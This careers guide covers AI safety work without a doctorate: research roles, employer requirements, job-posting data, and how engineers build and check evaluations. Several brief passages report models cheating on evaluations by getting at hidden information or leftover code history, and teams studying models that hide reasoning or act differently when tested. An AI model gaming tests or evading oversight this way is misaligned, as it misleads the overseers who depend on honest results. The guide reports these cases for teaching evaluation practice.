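# Careers in AI safety without a doctorate: research engineering, research assistance and other supporting work

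## How AI safety research is divided between the people who do it

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, whether the harm comes from a system's own behaviour or from people who misuse it. Career guides often use the narrower term "alignment" instead, which means getting an AI system to aim at what its developers and users want.

Most AI safety research happens at AI companies, government institutes, nonprofits and universities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build some of the most capable models and employ safety teams to study them. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation work on the same problems for their governments. METR, an American nonprofit, independently tests the newest models because the companies have incentives to build ever more capable systems, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit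 evaluating frontier AI systems?* *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, names university groups at MIT, Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, and adds that a lot of relevant academic work isn't labelled "safety".

Nobody has a firm count of the people working on AI safety, but the newest estimates are of a few thousand. 80,000 Hours gives that figure for people focused on the most important risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can), in a passage quoted in Sulzhenko's *What do I mean by AI Safety?*. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, is "pretty confident" that thousands rather than tens of thousands of people work on misalignment. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, also from 80,000 Hours, gives earlier figures of a few dozen full-time people in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025. The figure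 of 300 that still circulates is a 2022 estimate of technical researchers alone. In January 2023, Hilton's *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* raised 80,000 Hours' estimate for the field to 400.

*Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Mint's reprint of Parmy Olson's March 2026 Bloomberg column, estimates that 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI work full-time on safety. The companies declined to give Olson any staff numbers, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Anthropic, which accounted for 119 of the 373, objected that the estimate was much too low. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also objected, but none of the three provided a corrected figure.

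One difficulty is deciding whom to count. A contractor spent several weeks of spring 2026 mapping the whole field for MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs new researchers with mentors. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026), the contractor's account of the work, reports that one man appeared in senior positions at four organisations, apparently because he funds so many of them. The contractor was not included in any headcount.

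### Experiments and theory

Technical safety research ranges from experiments on existing models, which researchers call empirical work, to theory about future ones. METR's best-known result is empirical. According to Business Standard, METR found that the length of the tasks AI systems could complete on their own, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person, doubled about every seven months over six years. Finding this out required giving models tasks and seeing how they did.

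Theoretical work is closer to mathematics and philosophy. One of 80,000 Hours' examples is *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu. They imagine an AI that predicts what a security camera will show and can tell that a thief has tampered with the camera. The problem is how to train the AI to report the theft when its trainers see only the picture and would reward it for saying that all is well. They propose training methods and then look for conceivable cases in which each one would fail, which they can do without running a model.

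### From a question to a published result

Producing a number like METR's takes several kinds of work. Someone first has to decide that task length is worth measuring, when most other measures would reveal less about how much an AI can do unsupervised. Researchers call the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing "research taste". It matters a great deal because even a flawless experiment wastes a year if the question is dull.

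The next job is to design the test. Someone has to decide which tasks to include, who will time the humans, how skilled those humans should be, and whether a model succeeds if it completes most of a task and then stops. These are research decisions too, but a person can be good at them without having thought of the original question.

Then somebody has to carry it out. An engineer writes the software that gives each model its instructions and tools, runs the model on every task many times, and records what it did. Someone else finds and pays people to do the same tasks while being timed. Somebody also has to read the records, because a cheat that slips past the checker counts as a success and makes the model look more capable than it is. METR found that an unreleased OpenAI model had repeatedly cheated on hard evaluations by getting at hidden information. Once the data are clean, the team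 can fit the trend, argue about whether it holds up, and write the paper.

People use the word "research" for choosing a question, designing a test and carrying it out. These tasks require different abilities, so using one word for all three causes a lot of confusion about who is qualified to do research.

### Leads and contributors

The usual division of research jobs in the field is based on who chooses the projects. It goes back to Shah (2021), in *FAQ*, a page of career advice by Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind. He separated research leads, who propose projects, from research "helpers", who carry them out. Rogers-Smith (2022), in *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, copied most of Shah's list, with acknowledgement, but called the helpers "contributors", a term still in use. On this account, a lead adds value mainly by picking and running good projects,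 and a contributor by getting projects done quickly.

Rogers-Smith lists the skills for each role. In the table, "machine learning" means methods by which software learns from data, and "machine learning engineering" means building and training such software.

| Role | What the person does | Skills that Rogers-Smith lists |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical research lead | Proposes and leads projects on current models | Strong research taste; strong knowledge of alignment and machine learning; moderate programming and machine learning engineering |
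| Empirical research contributor | Works in a team on projects that others proposed | Strong programming; in most jobs, strong machine learning engineering; moderate research taste and knowledge of alignment |
| Theoretical research lead | Proposes and leads projects that take mostly thinking and writing | Extremely strong research taste and judgement of evidence; strong knowledge of alignment |
| Professor | Leads research, teaches, and supervises students | Strong research taste; strong knowledge of AI; moderate technical communication |
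| Software engineer | Builds tools for very large models; tidies code so that experiments run faster | Strong software engineering, sometimes with no machine learning |

The empirical lead and the empirical contributor need many of the same skills in different amounts. A contributor with no research taste would get stuck the first time an experiment gave a strange result, because the lead is often unavailable to decide what to try next. A lead who can't program can't tell whether a result is a discovery or a bug. Job titles blur the distinction further. When Rogers-Smith wrote, DeepMind had separate "Research Scientist" and "Research Engineer" posts, while Anthropic called everyone a "Member of Technical Staff". An engineer at DeepMind could still lead a project by persuading a manager and some colleagues that it was worth doing, though the company expected this only of scientists.

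Theoretical work has very few contributor posts. In May 2022 Rogers-Smith knew of only one employer that offered them, the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. 80,000 Hours adds a few at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and guesses that most of the rest belong to PhD students working on their professors' projects.

The most likely reason is that theorists have little work they can delegate. The lead of an experimental project can describe a test to an engineer and look at the results a week later. In theoretical work, each step of the argument determines what to try next, so whoever does the work also chooses its direction. A junior researcher also can't run an experiment to find out whether they have gone wrong. Rogers-Smith says this lack of feedback is why theoretical leads need such unusual judgement. The Alignment Research Center said it would hire people with no research background, but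 the signs of fit it listed were close to a description of a lead: creativity, experience with proofs or algorithms, broad knowledge of mathematics and computer science, and having already thought a lot about alignment.

### What a doctorate trains

Students earn a doctorate, or PhD, by doing original research under a supervisor, usually for three to six years, and writing a thesis on it. Most people who lead AI safety projects have one. Rogers-Smith thinks this is because doctorates teach research skills that are hard to learn elsewhere, above all research taste. Ideally, a graduate can set and carry out their own research agenda.

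Doctoral students learn to do research largely because of the conditions they work under. They have a lot of freedom and weak incentives (it is hard to get fired), and may go a long time without learning whether their work is any good. Those who get through this have had years of practice at choosing a question, sticking with it when nothing works, and noticing when to drop it. The same conditions make some students miserable. Rogers-Smith warns that people drift into PhDs because that is the default for those who did well as undergraduates, and then burn out.

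People in the field disagree about whether a PhD is worthwhile. Rogers-Smith attributes most of the disagreement to different views of how effectively a PhD trains taste and skills useful for alignment, and the rest largely to different views of how soon AGI will arrive. In his guide, he counts ten people without PhDs who were doing a lead's work in April 2022 and clearly deserved funding, though he adds that several of them might do much better work five years later if they took the degree. He thinks guidance from a great researcher and practice in a good environment matter most. A PhD is the most common way to get both, but a job in industry sometimes provides them.

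A doctorate is much worse at teaching engineering than at teaching research taste. Rogers-Smith calls academia a generally poor place to learn engineering, because a student's peers probably aren't excellent engineers and the supervisor probably won't spend much time helping. A person could therefore spend five years on a PhD and improve their research taste without getting much better at engineering, which is what contributors mainly do.

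### Iterators, connectors and amplifiers

MATS classifies people by their strengths rather than by jobs such as "lead" and "contributor". In the winter and spring of 2024, yams (a username), Jones and colleagues held 31 interviews for MATS with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others, and sorted the talent these people wanted into three types.

Iterators are strong experimenters who run a test, learn from it and quickly set up the next one. The report's main example is Ethan Perez, who has contributed to a wide range of experimental projects. Connectors, such as Paul Christiano, think conceptually and link theory to experiment. They can usually run experiments too, but they choose them based on their own picture of the problem. Amplifiers know enough to be useful researchers but work best as managers and communicators, often as deputy to someone with stronger research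 taste.

The report's other examples of iterators include Chris Olah and Neel Nanda, who set the direction of their own research, so the term is not another word for "contributor". Iterators differ from connectors in how they develop. Even an inexperienced iterator can be useful on somebody else's question, while inexperienced connectors tend not to contribute much until they have spent a long time reading and arguing with experts. Iterators who run enough experiments and follow the field's debates may acquire research taste, though some never lead a team.

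Employers' hiring preferences followed from this. The safety teams at the large AI companies most wanted experienced iterators. They had a backlog of experiments to run and of questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments, so they were short of people both to design tests and to carry them out. Organisations with fewer than ten staff also put iterators first. Most small research groups had grown up around one connector's ideas and had little use for a second connector. Organisations of ten to thirty people put amplifiers ahead of iterators because they had begun to need managers. One interviewee, asked whether their organisation could use another "big ideas" guy, said the ideas "would have to be really good".

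These preferences date from 2024, and demand for beginners looks weaker now. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, whose main complaint was a shortage of senior researchers to supervise junior ones. The shortage had made employers extremely selective, and automation was raising the standard for what a person had to contribute.

The jobs described in the following sections are open to people without a doctorate, and none requires choosing a research agenda. Research engineers run experiments and usually design a good part of them, so they need some taste, though less than a lead. Research assistants mostly carry out what a supervisor has planned, at least at first. Security specialists and engineers who build safeguards into products design and test systems, and may not have a research question. Research managers and operations staff are amplifiers.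 They don't have to run experiments, but a research manager needs to follow them well enough to notice when a project isn't making progress.

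## What employers require in degrees and experience

None of the employers compared here strictly requires a PhD for safety research, even in senior posts. Some ask for one "or equivalent experience", and others don't mention degrees at all. They ask for many other things, though, and it is often unclear from an advert how much each one matters.

### How to read an advert

Anthropic's advert for a *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* sorts its criteria into separate lists. The job is to run machine learning experiments on the behaviour of powerful models. Under "You may be a good fit if you", Anthropic asks for significant experience in software, machine learning or research engineering, some experience of contributing to empirical AI research, and some familiarity with technical safety research. Under "Strong candidates may also", it adds experience of writing papers and of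 working with language models, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding what it does well) and large shared codebases. In the last list, Anthropic says candidates do not need all the skills the job uses or any "formal certifications or education credentials".

Further down, Anthropic requires a bachelor's degree in a related field "or equivalent experience". Someone who never went to university but has written serious software for years can therefore apply, which is consistent with the line about credentials. In a later London version, *Research Engineer / Scientist*, the company accepts any equivalent combination of education, training and experience.

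So the first list rules out many more people than the degree requirement, which rules out almost nobody. A new graduate with only coursework would struggle to claim "significant" engineering experience, and "some" research experience presumably means having worked on at least one real project. Papers are a bonus, but the duties include contributing ideas, figures and text to them, so even an unpublished write-up of an experiment is worth showing.

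### Degree lines at other employers

OpenAI puts all its qualifications in a single list headed "You might thrive in this role if you", so applicants can't tell which ones are essential. The list for *Researcher, Safety Oversight* includes a "Ph.D. or other degree" in computer science, machine learning or a related field, so a PhD is hardly a requirement. It also includes at least four years in AI safety and at least four in research engineering, which are much harder to get than the degree. The person hired will also set research directions, so this is a job for a research lead, although the title is just "Researcher".

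OpenAI doesn't mention degrees for two similar jobs. *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* is aimed at people with strong hands-on experience of training, evaluating or debugging large models. *Researcher, Agent Safety, Oversight and System Mitigations* is open to "a researcher or engineer" who can reason about security. A background in security or AI control (ways to prevent harm from an AI that may be working against its users) is "welcome but not required". But OpenAI wants a PhD or equivalent research experience for its general alignment researcher post. The company seems to let each team set its own degree requirements.

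Google DeepMind's adverts are easier to read because they separate "minimum" from "preferred" qualifications. *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) requires a bachelor's degree or equivalent practical experience, three years in software development, machine learning engineering or research, and experience of working with research teams. It doesn't list a PhD even as a preferred qualification. For *Research Engineer, Safety Oversight, DeepMind* (2026), the company prefers a master's or a PhD but accepts a bachelor's or equivalent experience.

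In 2022, DeepMind did not expect a PhD from research engineers or software engineers on its safety teams. It was stricter with research scientists. It would consider those without a PhD if they could show comparable research skill, but said it did not expect to see such candidates in practice. Google DeepMind repeated the policy in February 2025, but left out the remark about not expecting such candidates.

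As of mid-2026, requirements varied by post. Google DeepMind's *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind* (2026) requires a PhD or equivalent practical experience, six years' work on machine learning and language models, and at least one scientific publication. For a scientist who would model risks and work on governance, Google DeepMind asks for a PhD in economics, philosophy or a scientific or technical subject, or equivalent practical experience, plus three years of research in AI safety or governance.

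Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Frontier Safety Loss of Control, DeepMind* (2026) requires a bachelor's degree or equivalent, the lowest degree requirement of these scientist posts. It may still be among the hardest to qualify for, because it also requires two kinds of experience that most people with a PhD in machine learning lack: work in "a frontier AI research and development environment" (roughly, a place that develops the most capable models) and experience with the risks of such models.

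The UK's AI Security Institute asks applicants for evidence of work rather than degrees. Its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advert, for a team that studies whether AI systems can hide their reasoning or behave differently during tests, requires every applicant to have a record of relevant, high-quality work. This can include blog posts and other public contributions as well as technical publications. The institute's *Misuse Red Team* advert, for people to attack the safeguards on AI models, is more demanding. Its first list includes peer-reviewed publications at top machine learning conferences or in journals, though the institute describes the list as examples of expertise and doesn't expect one applicant to have everything on it. An engineer with an excellent blog and no papers would still do better to apply to the first team.

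METR, the nonprofit that tests new AI models, lists no degree requirement on its *Careers* page, which describes a series of tests and interviews. METR says in *Member of Technical Staff, Research* that it judges candidates mainly on work tests. For its *Senior Software Engineer* post, the ideal candidate has at least seven years of professional experience, though METR will consider people who show equivalent expertise through open-source work or a portfolio. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, asks for a PhD or equivalent professional experience for a post that involves supervising early-career researchers.

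The table compares one post at each of the five main employers.

| Post | Required or expected | Preferred | Expressly not needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, research engineer or scientist | Bachelor's or equivalent experience; significant engineering; some AI research | Papers; work with language models and reinforcement learning | Formal credentials; every skill the job uses |
| OpenAI, agent safety researcher or engineer | Strong systems or security instincts; ability to build experiments (all in one list) | Background in AI control or security | That same background |
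| Google DeepMind, research engineer | Bachelor's or equivalent experience; three years' work; experience with research teams | Applied safety research; training large models | – |
| AI Security Institute, research engineer | Strong software engineering; a record of good work; ability to supervise AI agents | Work with very large models; open-source contributions | Meeting all the preferred items |
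| METR, senior software engineer | Seven years' experience, or equivalent open-source work or portfolio | – | – |

### Anthropic's staff and the title "Member of Technical Staff"

According to Anthropic's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, about half of the company's technical staff have PhDs, and about half had no machine learning experience before they joined. Some never went to college. All of its papers have engineers as authors, often as first author, which in machine learning usually means the person who did most of the work.

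These figures are encouraging because they show that Anthropic hires many people without doctorates. However, they cover all technical staff, most of whom don't work on safety. The two halves also overlap by an unknown amount, since a physicist with a doctorate and no machine learning background belongs to both. Estimating an applicant's odds would require knowing how many people of each kind applied.

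Anthropic's *Join the team making AI safe*, an earlier version of the page from 2025, includes the sentence "We do not require PhDs or previous ML experience". Anthropic also explained that everyone it hired for research or engineering had the same title, "Member of Technical Staff", because large models had removed the old boundary between the two kinds of work. The current page has neither statement, though it still describes engineers who do lots of research and researchers who do lots of engineering.

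Anthropic found that most candidates were strong in either engineering or research, so it interviews the two groups differently, even for jobs with the same title. It advises engineers to apply as engineers.

Other employers have also moved towards combining engineering and research roles. METR used to take separate applications for research engineers and scientists, machine learning research engineers and scientists, and leaders of research streams. METR's *Member of Technical Staff* merged them all. The advert covers both people who would choose projects and people who would carry them out, so applicants can't tell from the title which METR has in mind for them. Google DeepMind's AGI safety team, in its 2026 hiring post, also thinks of its role as "member of technical staff", with some people leaning towards engineering and others towards science, though Google still advertises the jobs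 separately. Some of the team's jobs don't need an experienced researcher, but its researchers do have to be fairly skilled engineers, so a PhD without programming ability isn't enough.

The AI Security Institute still uses separate titles for scientists and engineers. On its Misuse Red Team, scientists usually choose the questions, design the experiments and take responsibility for the conclusions, while engineers build the systems the experiments need and are responsible for their speed and reliability. Staff can alternate between the two roles. Where an employer uses one title for everybody, applicants have to check the listed duties to see which kind of work a job involves.

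### Three years of job postings

The largest count of skills in demand across the field comes from the job board run by 80,000 Hours, which carried 3,654 postings in AI safety and security between 13 March 2023 and 9 March 2026. The board's staff tag each posting with the main skills it calls for, often two or three. In 2026 a fellow on the Astra Fellowship, an AI safety programme, got the data from 80,000 Hours and counted the tags.

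Research was the most common tag, at 43% of postings. Policy followed at 24.4%, then software engineering at 20.7%, operations at 19.2%, information security (protecting systems and data from theft and attack) at 18.7%, management at 14% and outreach at 6.9%. The operations figure is too high because the tag also covered strategy jobs until mid-2024. A rough correction lowers it to about 15%.

The mix depends heavily on who is hiring:

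| Type of employer | Postings | Most common tags |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 645 | Information security 48.7%; software engineering 39.2%; research 37.1% |
| Non-governmental organisations | 440 | Research 46.6%; policy 30%; outreach 21% |
| Public institutions | 386 | Policy 54.9%; research 48.2%; software engineering 23.6% |
| Universities | 229 | Research 85.6%; policy 22.3%; information security 19.7% |

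The board listed more security jobs than research jobs at the AI companies. Of the 386 postings from public bodies, 215 came from the UK AI Security Institute, and a third of those required software engineering. Only 20 postings from the other public bodies required it in three years, or 11.7% of their total.

The analyst picked out 349 leadership jobs with words such as "Chief", "Head", "Director" or "Founder" in the title. Just over half had a management tag, 35.5% operations and 33.8% policy, but only 8.6% had research and 2.9% software engineering. The search caught people who run organisations and departments, but would miss a scientist who leads a team under the title "Member of Technical Staff". The low share for research therefore isn't evidence that research leaders don't need research skill.

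The count has other limits. Employers fill some jobs without advertising, especially senior ones, and 80,000 Hours lists only jobs that it thinks could do a lot of good. A posting may cover several hires or be one of several for the same hire. The four types of employer in the table account for 1,700 postings, less than half the total, because the analyst left out organisations that were hard to classify, many of them small companies. The percentages also pool three years in which the work changed quickly, so they are a poor guide to what employers want now.

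Some of the 57% of postings without a research tag still require research skill. The tags cover only the most important skills, so the board's staff may reasonably leave research off the tags for a job that needs some. METR's senior software engineer role is a likely example. Software is the main skill, but the engineer has to find improvements to METR's research workflows, which is hard without understanding how the experiments work. The AI Security Institute explicitly requires research engineers on its Model Transparency team to understand what research scientists need.

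It is unclear how often this happens, because the 57% also includes many policy, security and operations jobs that don't involve running experiments. Of the postings tagged software engineering, 48% were also tagged research, which is probably a lower limit on how often research skill helps an engineer.

### Asking employers directly

Two studies from 2025 asked employers what they want, which a count of tags can't reveal. Later sections draw on both.

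John Teichman conducted and analysed all 23 of the late-2025 interviews for MATS Research and wrote the report. He spoke mostly to founders, hiring managers, and team and programme leaders. MATS used its own knowledge of the field to choose the organisations, which included AI companies, nonprofits, safety businesses, think tanks, government bodies and funders. Most of the interviews were about technical work, so the findings on policy jobs are based on fewer interviews.

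Teichman describes the result as a synthesis of impressions, and he mostly doesn't say how many interviewees held each view. MATS runs a fellowship, so it has a stake in the answers, including the finding that fellowships play a crucial role in hiring. That finding is still quite plausible, since employers do hire from fellowships. MATS also did not formally check how well the predictions in its 2024 report had held up.

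The other study is a survey that Conor Barnes and Benjamin Todd ran for 80,000 Hours a few months before September 2025. They received responses from 38 people running leading organisations that work on making AGI go well. The questions included what sort of people the organisations would hire in the coming years, how applicants could build the skills to get a job, and which qualities were hardest to find. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) is a short newsletter that gives the main answers, but not the response rate, the organisations' names or how many people gave each answer. The survey is therefore only weak evidence of how common a view is among employers, though it is good evidence that some of them hold it.

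Several of the 38 thought that someone talented, or with one to three years of relevant experience, could learn enough about AI from a fellowship or a course at BlueDot, which teaches AI safety to newcomers. They had trouble finding good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. Barnes concluded that nobody needs ten years' experience or a rare skill to contribute.

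MATS's interviewees sound much more demanding. They wanted people who could work with minimal supervision and contribute straight away. The two sources conflict much less than they seem to, because Barnes's respondents made an exception for technical AI research, the subject of most of MATS's interviews. A short course may be enough for someone who already knows how to run an office or draft legislation, but it won't make a beginner into a research engineer.

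### Why a low degree requirement can go with a high bar

Employers in technical research have good reason to insist on experience but little reason to insist on degrees. MATS Research found that each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before supervision suffers, even when there is money to hire more. A weak hire therefore takes up time that the team can't replace. A degree is poor evidence that someone will need little help, so employers rely on finished work and recommendations from colleagues they trust.

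An advert can be open to juniors and still require experience that most of them lack. *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, an advert for the AI Security Institute's Alignment Red Team, is open to applicants at every level from junior to principal. Its essential requirements include working autonomously on complex projects and having completed at least one substantial research project in AI safety, security or alignment that involved a good deal of engineering and experiment design.

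Even when employers don't require a PhD, applicants who have one tend to have an advantage, because they have spent years producing the papers and finished projects these employers ask for, with a supervisor and usually a stipend. Other applicants have to produce comparable work in an engineering job, on a fellowship, or in their evenings and weekends.

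## Research engineering: building and running experiments

Research engineers write the software for experiments, run it, and check whether the results are right. Daniel Ziegler, then a research engineer on OpenAI's safety team, said in *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) that he prototyped researchers' ideas and experimented to see what mattered.

The projects vary a lot. Anthropic's alignment engineers might train a model to get around the company's safety techniques, to see how well those techniques work. They might also build tools for testing jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. One of the most common tasks is building an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do.

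### From a vague question to test cases

Suppose a company is about to replace one AI agent with another. Both tidy folders, rename files and fill in spreadsheets on people's computers. The research lead asks an engineer whether the new agent is "more careful" than the old one.

Nobody can measure that as it stands. The engineer might propose giving both agents tasks in which the user has said to leave certain files alone, and counting how often each agent changes or deletes one. This misses many other kinds of carelessness, such as emailing the wrong person. But two people looking at the same folder would nearly always agree on whether the agent had failed, which is the standard that Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sets for a good task. The lead should agree to the definition before the engineer builds anything, because it determines what the final number means.

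In one test case, the user asks for more disk space and mentions that the tax records have to stay. Deleting the tax folder would free the most space, but the agent can free enough by emptying the downloads folder. The engineer also needs cases in which the user does want something deleted, because otherwise an agent that never deletes anything would get a perfect score. Anthropic had a similar problem when it tested whether Claude searched the web at the right times. It needed both questions that called for a search and questions that Claude should answer from memory, because testing only the first kind could have produced a model that searched for almost everything.

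Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks, which is enough when each change to an agent has a large effect. Comparing two finished agents usually takes more. An engineer who wants 400 tasks will probably have a language model draft most of them, then throw out the ambiguous and impossible ones. Writing a reference solution for each task, meaning an answer that passes, helps because it proves that the task is possible and that the scoring works. Anthropic has found that when a strong model fails a task in all of many attempts, the task is usually broken.

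### The software that runs the models

Many engineers would build this test in the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, a free framework for evaluating language models. An Inspect evaluation has three main parts. The dataset holds the test cases, here the 400 requests and a list of the files to protect. The solver determines what happens to each case, which can range from a single question to a long session in which the agent uses tools. The scorer marks the result.

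Inspect also has a sandbox that isolates code a model writes or runs, which matters when the agents under test delete files. Its log viewer lets the engineer read each run step by step. The engineer can run the same test on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others by changing one setting. The UK AI Security Institute supplies more than 200 ready-made evaluations.

Many of these evaluations are in *Inspect Evals*, a public collection maintained by Generality Labs, a London nonprofit. Newcomers could once show their skill by contributing code, but the maintainers now accept code only from people they have approved in advance. Anyone can still report a faulty evaluation and upload the logs that show the problem.

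Engineers use the PyTorch library to train models and examine what happens inside them, Kubernetes to spread jobs over a cluster of machines, and Harbor to run large numbers of agents in separate containers. The library *evalci* (2026) puts proper error bars on comparisons between models. Nearly all of this work is in Python, and coding agents now write much of the code.

### Scoring the answers and checking the scorer

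A short program can compare the protected files before and after each run. This takes little compute and gives the same result every time. But if the agent asks whether it may delete the tax records and the user (played by another language model) says yes, the program will still count the deletion as a failure, although the agent did nothing wrong.

To catch such cases, the engineer can have a language model read the transcript (the record of the run) and judge whether the user gave permission. Anthropic recommends scoring with code where possible and with a model where necessary, and closely comparing the model's judgments with those of human experts.

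One way to do this is to have two people label 100 transcripts without seeing the judge's verdicts. If the two often disagree, the definition of permission is too vague, and a better judge won't help. If they agree with each other but not with the judge, the engineer rewrites the judge's instructions and tests them on fresh transcripts. The overall rate of agreement is misleading because when agents fail only 5% to 8% of the time, a judge that passed every run would agree with the humans more than 90% of the time. The sample therefore needs plenty of failures, and the engineer should count missed failures and false alarms separately.

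The choice of judge also adds uncertainty that most error bars leave out. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured how much results varied with the judge model and the wording of its prompt. In applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors (the typical size of the error due to chance) were 53% to 70% too small, so the real uncertainty was two to three times what a normal analysis would report.

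### Bugs that look like results

Bugs that produce a believable number are harder to catch than bugs that stop the program. In the file test, a run that crashes after ten seconds leaves every protected file untouched, so a scorer that doesn't check for crashes counts it as a pass. If the new agent crashes more often than the old one, it will seem more careful.

Experienced teams make mistakes like this too. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the reference answer was "96.124991…", that some tasks were unclear, and that others were impossible to reproduce exactly. The score rose to 95% after the bugs were fixed and the model was run with less restrictive software. In some of its tasks, METR told agents to reach a certain score, but the grader required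 them to exceed it, so models that followed the instructions were marked lower than models that ignored them.

Bugs can also inflate a model's score. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the history of code changes left over from earlier runs. *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, a blog post by Arize, which sells evaluation software, describes a newer model that appeared to have improved a lot. An Anthropic engineer named Buleandra was about to share the result with the company's researchers, but read the transcripts first. The new model tended to limit how many rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the test software. Much of the improvement disappeared when he fixed the defect.

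Reading transcripts is slow, but it is the best defence against such errors. Another useful check is to run the same model twice and compare the results, as in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). If a test keeps finding large differences between the two runs, it can't be trusted to compare different models. It also helps to check for bugs as carefully after a welcome result as after a disappointing one, which few people do by instinct.

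### Whether a 3-point difference is real

Suppose the bugs are fixed and the experiment has finished. The old agent failed 32 of its 400 cases (8%) and the new one failed 20 of its 400 (5%), so the new agent looks better by 3 percentage points.

The engineer now has to work out how far chance alone could have moved that figure. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formulas. If each agent faced its own random set of cases, the standard error of the difference is

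√(0.08 × 0.92 / 400 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 400) ≈ 0.0174, or 1.74 points.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 3.4 points, so the interval runs from −0.4 to 6.4. Intervals calculated this way contain the true difference in about 95 of every 100 experiments. This interval includes both zero and 6, so the new agent may be no better than the old one, or it may be 6 points better.

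The test was too small to settle the question. An experiment's power is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. For a true difference of 3 points, each agent needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.08 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.95) / 0.03² ≈ 1,050 cases.

With 400 cases, the power is only about 40%, so the experiment was more likely than not to miss a real 3-point improvement from the new agent. The engineer could have calculated this before spending any money, using a guess at the failure rates.

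But 1,050 cases may not be necessary. If both agents faced the same 400 cases, the engineer can compare their results case by case, which statisticians call a paired analysis. Pairing removes the noise that arises when one agent happens to get more hard cases than the other. How much pairing helps depends on how many cases both agents failed.

| How the engineer chose the cases | 95% margin on the 3-point difference |
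|---|---|
| Different cases for each agent | ±3.4 |
| Same cases, no failures in common | ±3.5 |
| Same cases, 15 failures in common | ±2.3 |
| Same cases, all 20 of the new agent's failures in common | ±1.7 |
| Different cases for each agent, but only 100 separate situations, each worded four ways with the same result every time | ±6.8 |

With 15 failures in common, the same percentages are fairly good evidence that the new agent is better. The last row shows the opposite danger, because four wordings of one situation are not independent tests. If an agent always treats them alike, 400 cases provide no more evidence than 100 would. Miller found that allowing for related questions made the standard error three times as large on one popular reading test.

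Running each case several times also helps, because a model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that in paired comparisons this variation between attempts usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, two models normally have to differ by about 11 points before the difference is statistically significant. Pairing the questions and averaging over repeated answers cuts this to between 2 and 4 points. But repetition can't make up for a narrow set of questions. If every case involves tax records, running each one ten times won't show how the agents treat photographs.

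The lead chose the question, but the engineer still has several decisions to make. More cases take more money and time, while repeated runs are easy to set up but only help with one kind of noise. Adding 100 cases at a time and stopping as soon as the difference becomes significant would be cheating, even if unintentional, because each check is another opportunity for a chance difference to look like a finding.

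The engineer should also ask whether the comparison is what the company most needs to know. The new agent damaged protected files in 5% of the test tasks, so its true rate on tasks like these is probably between 3% and 7%. This result is much firmer than the comparison, and it is arguably a good reason not to release either agent. A good engineer would tell the lead this without being asked.

### Writing it up

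The write-up defines failure, gives the number of cases and the margin of error, lists which runs were left out and why, and reports how often the judge disagreed with people. Miller recommends printing the number of questions and the standard error next to every score.

The write-up also has to avoid exaggeration. A fall from 8% to 5% is a cut of more than a third, and someone will want to describe it that way in the announcement. The engineer is often in the best position to object, because they know that the whole difference is 12 runs out of 800.

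### Companies, government, nonprofits and universities

Engineers at AI companies work with unreleased models in a large shared codebase. MATS Research found that companies and safety organisations wanted people who could navigate such code and coordinate with other teams. Both skills are hard to practise alone. The engineers' experiments can directly affect company decisions. For example, some run by Anthropic's alignment engineers feed into its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Adding safeguards to released products is usually a separate job.

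Engineers at the UK's AI Security Institute test models from several companies, often before release, and report to officials as well as to other researchers. The institute's Model Transparency team studies whether models can hide their reasoning or recognise when they are being tested. The institute expects engineers on this team to speed up experiments and build tools that the whole team can use. They may also help review companies' arguments that a model is safe.

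Engineers on another AI Security Institute team, which studies AI's effects on society, have quite different projects. One project in the team's *Research Engineer* advert is building an online game in which several people and AI systems talk to one another. Applicants need experience in at least one of data engineering, machine learning engineering and web development, so a web developer who can follow recent machine learning papers could qualify without having trained a model. The institute offers freedom from product pressure and chances to publish, but staff need security clearance.

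Small nonprofits have fewer specialists, so the engineer who writes the test may also have to rent the computers, pay the human testers and draft the blog post. This fits yams and colleagues' finding that the smallest organisations prefer iterators to machine learning engineers. An engineer probably learns research faster at a small nonprofit than in a narrow post at a large company, provided somebody experienced has time to help.

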